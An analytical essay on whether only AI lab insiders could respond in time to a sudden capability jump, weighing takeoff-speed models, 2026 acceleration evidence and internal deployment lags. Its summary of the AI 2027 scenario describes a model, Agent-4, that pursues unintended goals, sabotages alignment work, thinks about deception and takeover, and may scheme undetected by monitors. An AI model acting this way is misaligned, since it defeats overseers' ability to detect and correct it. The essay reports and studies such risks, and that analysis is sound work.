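# Whether only AI lab insiders can act during a sudden jump in AI capability

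## The argument and the steps of acting during a jump

Some people in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, argue that if AI capability rose suddenly inside a single company, only that company's staff could respond in time. The argument concerns frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider here is an employee of such a lab who worries about catastrophic risk, such as people losing control of a system more capable than themselves.

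A lab produces a model in a training run, in which a large computing cluster adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. The model is trained first to predict text well and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The lab can start using it long before selling it. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, often before a public release and sometimes without one. If a lab's newest model helps build the next, the lab can pull ahead while the public still has the old product.

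A capability jump is a rise in what a lab's best model can do that is much faster than the preceding trend. Fast takeoff is the extreme version, the hypothesis that AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it in days to months. The window is the time between the first detectable sign of a jump and the point after which no response changes the outcome. The argument depends on how few people could act during it.

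### The premises

1. AI capability may jump inside one lab in a way that leaves only a short window.
2. To be useful, a response has to happen within that window.
3. Four advantages let insiders respond within it: they use new models first, they know things about training that nobody has written down, they can influence decisions informally and fast, and the leadership trusts them.
4. Nobody outside the lab has these advantages.
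5. Therefore only insiders can act usefully during a jump.

The conclusion follows only if the third premise means that the four advantages are necessary for acting in time. If they are only sufficient, an official with the legal power to order a shutdown, for example, might act in time without any of them, and the fourth premise would exclude nobody. So the argument also has to show that there is no other quick way to act.

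Each advantage corresponds to a step that any responder must take. First, someone has to notice that a model has become far more capable than its predecessor. Second, someone has to understand why, and whether the rise will continue. This may take tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain from practice and that documents do not convey. Third, someone has to get a decision made, for example to stop a training run or withdraw a model from internal use. Fourth, the people in charge have to trust someone with the access and computing power needed to carry it out. The response time is the total for all four steps, so a group that gets stuck at one step has not responded, even if it is quick at the other three. Different people may take different steps, though. An outside assessor could notice the change and an employee could report it to management.

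How much an advantage is worth depends on whether it is real, whether only employees have it, and whether it has ever changed a decision. If non-employees have it too, the advantage is still real, but employees share it with partial insiders, who are non-employees with some of an employee's access, information or influence. One example is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access to its models and records. The third condition is the hardest to meet, because an advantage can be real and exclusive to employees without ever having affected what a company did.

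The strong claim, which is the conclusion above, is that only insiders can act usefully during a jump. The weak claim is that insiders are better placed than others to act, without being the only ones who can. If W is the length of the window and R is a group's response time, the weak claim is that R(insiders) < R(outsiders), and the strong claim is that R(insiders) ≤ W < R(outsiders) for every outsider. Proof that insiders are faster therefore establishes the weak claim but not the strong one. The strong claim is false if the window is long enough for some outsiders to act, or if it is too short even for insiders.

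### Where the argument came from

The time pressure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), the notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises his scheme. Bostrom sorts the passage from human-level machine intelligence to something radically smarter by its length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days, and the length has implications for which responses are feasible. He models the speed as a ratio:

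rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first people supply the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

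Grace reconstructed the reasoning step by step and did not think it held. Her doubt is about the period before crossover, where Bostrom has to assume either that growth is already explosive or that crossover is close. In her example, a better search engine lets Google's employees find things 10 per cent faster. They spend about half a per cent of their working time searching, so Google saves 0.05 per cent of its labour and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback this weak takes a long time to matter. She also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. This matters for the insider argument, which places the jump inside one company.

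Bostrom's categories fit the insider argument badly. A takeoff of minutes or days would leave a safety team almost no time to act, while one of several years would also give legislators, journalists and rival firms time to act. The argument best fits a takeoff of some weeks or a few months, which falls between his fast and moderate cases. This is one reason why people who borrow his terms tend to use "fast" for longer takeoffs than he meant.

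Speed alone does not determine who will act. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety research organisation Redwood Research, gives a reason to expect that the group will be small. He argues that if takeoff is fast, the danger will not look much more obvious beforehand than it already does, so the people who already worry about it will do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will show up first in weaker systems, and industry will work on them for ordinary commercial reasons. In that case, he argues, worried researchers should look for the parts that industry will neglect.

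Shlegeris divides people into the worried and the unworried, and a worried academic counts for as much as a worried employee. He came closer to the insider argument in *Ten people on the inside* (2025), which imagines ten concerned staff in a careless company. The condition behind his 2022 point has also weakened, because the danger is now more obvious. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a week in which OpenAI's leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to the same report, the burst of progress was adding to a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go. Now that the press covers the danger in these terms, the world is somewhat closer to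 Shlegeris's slow case, in which other people are worried too.

The step from worried people to worried employees is clearest in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025), which Bilal Chughtai wrote shortly before he joined a lab's safety team. He reasons that technical safety work has an effect only if it influences an important system that a company later deploys. For an outsider's idea to do this, somebody who works on the system must read it, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and then use it. Getting an idea adopted takes fewer steps inside the lab, because part of a manager's job is to convince the relevant people that the work matters. If AGI is only a few years off, outside ideas have less time to be adopted. Chughtai also lists other benefits that closely match the four advantages. Employees may work with unreleased models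 well beyond the public state of the art, and they learn how a lab makes decisions, including the bureaucracy and politics involved.

He qualifies nearly all of this. One cannot always rely on the management line, he writes, and plenty of outside work has a large effect. His best example is AI control, a set of methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its developers. Redwood Research pioneered it, and the labs adopted it later. Outside organisations can also publicly contradict a lab about whether a model was safe to deploy, which its employees may not be free to do. Chughtai warns that changing a lab's priorities from within is probably far harder than recruits expect, and that employees' views are likely to drift towards those of their colleagues. Several commenters on the post disagreed over whether a lab's software tools speed up research, and one pointed instead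 to knowledge available only inside labs.

Chughtai's point is about short timelines, not fast takeoff. Timelines are the years before AGI arrives, and takeoff is what happens afterwards. The shorter chain he describes is for getting research findings into future models, which happens at the pace of research. During a jump, the same employees would instead need the standing to halt work that their employer wants to continue. A company that readily adopts its researchers' ideas may still be bad at stopping when they ask it to.

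### Who knows and who votes in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), is the fullest story of such a moment. It is a month-by-month scenario with two endings. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They presented the scenario as a best guess, with 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. It is limited as evidence because it shows only what well-informed people found plausible in April 2025, but it is detailed enough for readers to check who does what.

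In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses each model to speed up work on the next. In January 2027 it decides to keep a model named Agent-2 for internal use. Not counting spies, only 200 company researchers and 50 US officials know what the model can do. Of the 200, 140 work on capabilities, 25 on security, monitoring and control, 15 on the teams that apply the company's risk policies, and 10 on alignment, and the other 10 are executives. The scenario compares OpenBrain's security a year earlier to that of a company of about 3,000 people. If OpenBrain has about that many employees, more than nine in ten of them know no more than the public does, while 50 government officials are fully informed.

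Other outsiders fare worse. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government learns nothing about models used only inside the company. Congress and the courts might in principle stop the company, but Kokotajlo and colleagues judge them too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. The worried staff also lose influence. In May a defence contract makes security clearances compulsory, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will blow the whistle.

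In the story, the crisis comes in September with Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first signs come from monitoring by the previous model, Agent-3. Copies of Agent-4 perform better on some alignment tasks when noise disturbs their processing, which is what one would expect if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes that read the model's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover when the task doesn't call for them. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that such scheming could very plausibly go undetected. The alignment researchers circulate a memo and urge the leadership in a series of tense meetings to stop using Agent-4. The leadership is interested, but Agent-4 stays in use because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

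The deadlock ends in October, when a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, which has also begun to fear the company's power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees, and the concerned researchers brief it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4, and the worried members of the safety team have no further recourse. In the slowdown ending, two members vote the other way, and the committee decides 6 to 4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears.

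The slowdown then depends on outsiders. OpenBrain vets and brings in several dozen external alignment researchers, which quintuples its alignment expertise and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team isolates earlier versions of Agent-4, questions each one about the same research and finds that their answers contradict one another. The company finally shuts Agent-4 down because of these contradictions.

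In the story, insiders play a large part in the first two of the four steps and a small part in the others. They receive the warning and work out what it probably means, but they fail to move the decision through the company's own channels, and it comes to a vote only after somebody leaks a memo to the press. Staff do have informal power, but they use it to support the leadership when their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. Outsiders still could not have started without insiders, because there would have been no memo to leak. The story therefore fits the weak claim but contradicts the strong one, even though Kokotajlo and colleagues built the scenario around secrecy, speed and a single dominant company, the conditions most favourable to insiders. They first wrote the ending in which the safety team loses, which seemed most plausible to them, and later wrote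 the slowdown ending as a hopeful alternative.

### Which claim these writers hold

None of them states the strong claim. Bostrom's scheme concerns speed and leaves open who responds. Shlegeris's 2022 post is about who will be motivated. Chughtai makes the weak claim about research and names exceptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues depict the weak claim, but in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo put the hope of a safe outcome in urgent international coordination and transparency, which points away from the strong claim. The strong claim comes from combining Bostrom's speed, Shlegeris's worried minority and Chughtai's short chain, and leaving out the qualifications.

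Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that the world will have to handle a series of problems far faster than human institutions are designed to, and concludes that people should prepare in advance. Whether such preparation counts as acting during the jump depends on an ambiguity in the second premise, which could require a response to begin within the window or only to take effect there. On the latter reading, a legislator who wrote a shutdown rule a year earlier acts during the jump through that rule. *AI 2027* itself includes a similar measure, an emergency shutdown system for datacenters that government and company officials agree on in August. A more ambitious proposal, in an essay reported on by Axios' *First look* (2026), would change the first premise through a verified international slowdown, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a single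 year.

The numbered premises also rely on two assumptions that are not listed separately. One is that the jump happens in a single company. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, the leading company, OpenBrain, has two strong competitors only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Insiders at OpenBrain could then win their argument and still see a rival reach the same point a few weeks later, and staff at all three companies would be in a position to notice the jump.

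The other assumption is that employees are still involved in the work when the jump comes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* summarizes a talk on accountability in frontier labs. According to the talk, some accountability exists today because important decisions pass through people, who can object, leak or testify, but as the work moves to AI agents, the evidence of what a company is doing will be in the agents' logs instead. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, most of the humans at OpenBrain can no longer contribute anything useful by June 2027, three months before anyone suspects Agent-4. The best of them work in shifts around the clock just to keep up with what the models have done.

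## How much time a jump would leave

Even staff who still understand the work need enough days to act. The strong claim holds only for a window of middling length, long enough for insiders to respond and too short for everyone else:

R(insiders) ≤ W < R(fastest outsiders)

W is again the length of the window and R a group's response time, both now counted in days from the first detectable sign. R adds up the four steps:

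R = t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(carry out)

If officials first hear of a model at its public release, the weeks it spent in internal use count towards their t(notice).

### One week, two months, one year

No company or government has yet had to respond to a large capability jump, so the times below are assumptions, in days.

| Group | Notice | Understand | Decide | Carry out | Total |
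|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 21 |
| Government with powers ready | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| Embedded evaluators | 7 | 28 | 14 | 7 | 56 |
| Government without powers | 60 | 60 | 120 | 30 | 270 |

Insiders use the new model within days, test it for a week, and spend another week persuading the leadership. Embedded evaluators see the same records slightly later and take four times as long to interpret them, because they lack the staff's tacit knowledge. A prepared government already has a law that requires labs to report sharp gains and lets an official order a halt. Without such a law, officials learn of the model when it goes on sale and then have to legislate. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that tries to state OpenAI's case for a gradual takeoff, also says that governments need time to draft, approve and implement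 new measures.

With a window of one week, no one in the table responds in time, and insiders are two weeks late. Carrying out the response takes them four days, which leaves three to notice the jump, understand it and get a decision. That would be realistic only if the leadership had agreed beforehand on what would trigger a halt. Bostrom drew the same conclusion about takeoffs lasting minutes to days, in which he thought everything would depend on preparations already in place. But a board or a legislature can prepare too, so even a very short window doesn't mean that only insiders can act.

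The insider argument is about a two-month window. Insiders finish with 39 days to spare, and a government with powers ready also finishes in time, but a government without them is seven months too late. Embedded evaluators finish with only four days to spare, and they may in fact miss the window. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the inside study behind its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took eleven weeks. At that speed evaluators would need 105 days in all, although METR's team was not racing to meet a deadline. With a two-month window, the strong claim is therefore true only of a lab that has no quick evaluators and is in a country with no emergency law.

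If the jump took a year, even the government that starts from nothing could act in time, with 95 days left. If its legislature took eight months instead of four, it would miss the deadline by 25 days, but the evaluators and the better-prepared government would still act with most of the year left. Insiders would remain the fastest, consistent with the weak claim.

On these assumptions, the strong claim is true only for windows of 21 to 34 days. Without evaluators and emergency laws, it is true for windows of 21 to 269 days. Whether only insiders can act therefore depends heavily on what outsiders set up before the jump.

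### Models of an AI-driven acceleration

The usual reason to expect a short window is that AI systems may take over the research that produces better AI systems. Let G be the distance between the first sign and the point of no return, measured in years of progress at the old pace, and let a be the factor by which progress speeds up. Then W = G/a. If G is one year, a doubled pace leaves six months, a tenfold pace about 36 days, and a twentyfold pace 18 days, which is less than the insiders in the table need. The strong claim would then hold for accelerations between about 10 and 17 times. If G is three years, it would hold between about 31 and 52 times. Nobody knows G, and forecasts of the speedup vary enormously.

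The most detailed estimate is in a 2023 report by Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the report at length. Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. He estimates how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do every human job than one that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value. His distribution runs from one to nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with the most probability around four. He then adds feedback from exciting demonstrations, which attract investment, and from AI systems doing a growing share of the research. His simulation draws values for 16 main parameters and about 50 additional ones.

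In the median run, AI takes about three years to go from doing 20 per cent of jobs to being able to do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that systems far better than people follow within 1 to 12 months after that. The time left to act depends on what counts as the first sign of the jump. If it is AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, everybody in the table has time. If it is AI that can do all of them, the window could be one month, and only the insiders would be able to act in time.

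Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation of how quickly AI software could improve once AGI exists. It assumes that 20,000 researchers now double the software's quality every two years, or 40,000 researcher-years per doubling, and that the work will be 100 times harder by the time AGI exists. The next doubling would then take 4 million researcher-years. Training an AGI takes so much more computation than running one that a tenth of the training hardware could run 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher. In this example, the next doubling would take about a month.

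The calculation assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers. It may not, because they also need chips on which to run experiments. Economists describe such limits with a formula that combines two inputs, here compute C and cognitive labour L:

Y = [s·C^ρ + (1 − s)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, s is the weight of compute, and ρ expresses how well one input can replace the other. Davidson uses ρ = −0.5, which he takes from the economic settings most similar to this one. If s = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, Y is also 1. If labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, output rises only 3.3 times, and even with unlimited labour it never passes 4. Davidson's full model is less restrictive, because investment in chips grows too. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, he described a sceptical view he often heard from economists, that bottlenecks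 other than cognitive labour would limit the acceleration. In an extreme version, progress could speed up by at most two or three times, however much labour AI supplied.

He did not think the sceptics had settled the matter, and presented a tenfold rise in the pace of software progress as a real possibility. By his figures, algorithms were becoming about 0.4 orders of magnitude more efficient each year, so a tenfold speedup would produce a gain of four orders of magnitude in one year. He compared that to going most of the way from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but starting from a system that could already do all of a lab's research.

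One of three objections Davidson took up is that new ideas get harder to find. Suppose a single AGI writes three papers in three months and thereby doubles the number of copies that the same hardware can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish it in two months, so progress speeds up although each step is harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows. When each doubling takes d times the effort of the one before, the time per doubling is multiplied by d/2. At d = 4/3, as in the faster example, the doublings take 3, 2, 1⅓ months and so on, for a total of nine months. At d = 1.9 the total is five years. Davidson cited an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of ImageNet, an image-recognition test, which put d slightly below 2. He called the data very noisy, and a small error in d could turn a takeoff of months into one of years.

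Another objection is that each new model needs months of training. Davidson replied that a lab with a 10,000-fold software gain could train for one month instead of three and still keep a 3,333-fold gain. He added that many improvements need no new training run. He thought the strongest objection was the shortage of compute for experiments, but he did not find it decisive, because tireless AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear and learn more from each result.

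Davidson later returned to the question with Tom Houlden at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Their 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considers an acceleration through better software without extra chips. They guessed that there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. With G at one year, a threefold pace leaves four months and a tenfold pace leaves five weeks. On these estimates, the windows so short that only insiders might be able to act occur in the fastest fifth of outcomes.

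Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, gave a faster median forecast with a very wide range. In early 2025 his median guess was that a lab that had fully automated its research would speed up about 20 times for a few months or years. In his 25th-percentile case, progress is barely faster than before because AI researchers have to wait for the same limited chips. In his fast case, years of progress fit into months or even weeks. If G is one year, his median case leaves even insiders too little time, while his slow case leaves time for everyone. Greenblatt said that such forecasts extrapolate from a regime that nobody understands to a wildly different one.

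### The pace in 2026

Lab research is still some way from full automation, so the evidence from 2026 tests only the early part of these models. The broadest public measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen steadily. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024.

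That trend was faster than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress on three of four measures sped up relative to a straight line from 2023. The best fit uses separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep. So the field has already been through a modest jump, and it left years to respond.

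A single benchmark can move much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. By the ARC Prize Foundation's count, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. A score between 0 and 100 can rise sharply while the ability behind it grows smoothly, much as a pupil who grasps a method starts passing every question of that type. The rise does show that a lab's models can go from failing a type of task to mostly succeeding at it in half a year, which is less time than the unprepared government in the table needs.

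Evidence from inside the labs is more worrying, and it changed during the autumn. In September Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its research pace. In November METR, which had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

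The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for four fifths of the increase, AI alone brought it to about 1.7, short of a doubling. METR was still less reassured than Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

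The estimate is fragile. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices of analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The acceleration also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the trend has not changed, apart from one step. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

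Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say by exactly how much.

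Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but this figure could still be consistent with a doubled pace. With L = 12 and compute unchanged, output in the formula above rises 2.4 times. That would mean compute is already limiting research and further gains in labour would add little. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, and the redactions hide much of the information needed to decide between the two readings.

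OpenAI's figures use a different measure, log-perplexity. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and he wants labs to use the measure to set shared limits on how far they go. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for the 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

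The series covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so the sevenfold change is not necessarily a jump in overall capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same because OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. Part of the 2026 break is therefore a return to progress from pretraining. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that the held-out data set, the text kept out of training for the test, is small. The company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

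None of these measurements is of a fast takeoff. If G is one year, a doubled pace still leaves six months, which is enough for the evaluators, and for the government if its powers are already in place. But the factor may not stay near two, and recent forecasts have been too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes no bottleneck appears, which nobody outside the company can verify.

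Pachocki's essay also shows why a smooth curve is a poor guide to G. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, new abilities appeared at levels of log-perplexity that nobody had identified in advance. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, the models began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the 2026 rate. OpenAI does not know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

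## Noticing the jump: who sees a new model first

If new abilities can appear where nobody is testing for them, the people using the model are the most likely to find them. The insider argument depends on those people being employees. In a model's first weeks they mostly are, but a lab does not show a new model to all its staff at once, and some outsiders may see it before some employees do.

### From the training run to the public

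The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes the steps before the announcement.

During a training run, a lab saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model, and can test each one. Anthropic writes that early indications in training suggested Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. So the people following the run had a first sign of a jump before the model was finished.

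Internal tests come next and usually involve specialists, who may work with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards and complies with any request. This version reveals more about dangerous abilities than the finished product, which would refuse. Early signs from Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving a model to its staff. It wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

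Internal deployment began on 24 February. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. The company had worried about long tasks on networked systems, which are hard to reproduce in a test. Noticing a jump therefore depends on how many people use a model as well as how early they get it.

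Some outsiders also saw the model before the announcement, because Anthropic gave it to external testers, including government organisations, and to a few customers. On 7 April Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. The general public had to wait for Fable 5, a version of the same class of models, which was announced on 9 June according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

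Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes to a small number of trusted partners. Paying customers therefore cannot learn from using Fable 5 how good the underlying model is at breaking into computers.

### How far ahead the staff are

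Few dates are public for when labs began using their own models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, collects the ones they could find. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it in March 2023, so it already had a stronger model when ChatGPT surprised the public in November 2022. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that his company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024.

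| Model | In use inside the lab | How the public learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about September 2022 | release, March 2023 | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | leak, 26 March 2026 | 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, without the leak | 24 February 2026 | announcement, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | probably by mid-July 2026 | risk report, 14 August 2026 | about a month or more |

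Nolan (2026) first reported the accidental leak in *Fortune*, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* attributes it to a misconfigured content management system that made uploaded files public by default, exposing nearly 3,000 internal documents.

Suppose that internal use of Mythos Preview, which began on 24 February, had opened a two-month window that closed on 25 April. On the times assumed earlier, insiders would have responded by 17 March, nine days before the leak. A government with emergency powers needs 28 days once it has noticed, and the announcement would have left it only 18. The leak, which happened because somebody at Anthropic overlooked a default setting, would have left it 30, two more than it needed. This calculation overstates the outsiders'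 chances because the first sign came earlier, during training, but it also understates them because government testers had the model before the announcement.

Counting days also understates the lead when the jump is large. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the step from Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, to Mythos Preview as worth several release cycles. For six weeks, anyone at Anthropic with access was several ordinary releases ahead of the public. The same lag also puts outsiders further behind when progress speeds up. At twice the old pace, a six-month lag like GPT-4's covers a year of progress at the old rate. If the point of no return were a year of old-rate progress away, the public would first get the model on the day it became too late to act.

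Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Model 2 heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, but had no plans to offer it to anyone else. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Model 2 was a noticeable improvement for internal work, though a smaller one than Mythos Preview was over Opus 4.6.

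By the autumn the gap had apparently widened. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and recent breakthroughs that had shocked researchers. Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The article gives no test scores or dates of first use, so readers cannot work out the lag in days.

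Some public evidence supports the claim, however. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Another unreleased model, at OpenAI, helped to produce hundreds of mathematical results. In the replies that Mills printed, neither company's spokesperson disputed the gap between internal and released models. Employees may have been uneasy five months before the headlines. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* cites the commentator Andrew Curran, who thought that attitudes among his acquaintances at the labs had begun to shift in June, though this is only one man's impression.

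Noticing the jump early changed what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The signs during training led to the 24-hour review, and the company attributes its decision against general release to the large increase in capabilities. But early notice may have affected the release decision less than it seems. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. He also said that the feedback from testing, which included a small group of early users, had been overwhelmingly clear, so some of the information behind the decision may have come from outside the company.

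### Why so little reaches outsiders

Stix and colleagues give two reasons why labs may reserve more of their models for internal use. First, a strong model may be most valuable for AI research, and a lab could gain much more by automating its own researchers than it would earn by selling access. Second, a lab that expects the winner to take the whole market has reason to keep its best model away from competitors, who could learn from it. Safe Superintelligence, which intends to make a safe superintelligence its first product, has gone furthest in this direction, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep every earlier system to itself.

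Stix and colleagues also expect labs to examine internal models less carefully. A company tests a product partly to protect its reputation and satisfy customers, and these pressures are weaker when only its own staff use the model. Staff may then discover what the model can do by working with it. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025, when little was public, and called much of this speculative. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview shows that at least one lab has since tested a model before internal use, though the problems that came up afterwards support their point that staff may learn about a model by using it.

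Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why regulators know little about models used only inside a company. When a company sells a model, customers complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals study it, so regulators learn something even if the company tells them nothing. A model used only internally produces none of these signals, and regulators cannot reliably determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. They point out that the problem is circular, because regulators need information to oversee these systems but would need oversight to compel companies to provide it. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

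The 2026 cases suggest that "none" is too strong. A leaked file, a surprising proof and a newspaper's conversations with two dozen people were signals of internal models. But nobody could have relied on them to arrive in time, and most depended on something an insider had done.

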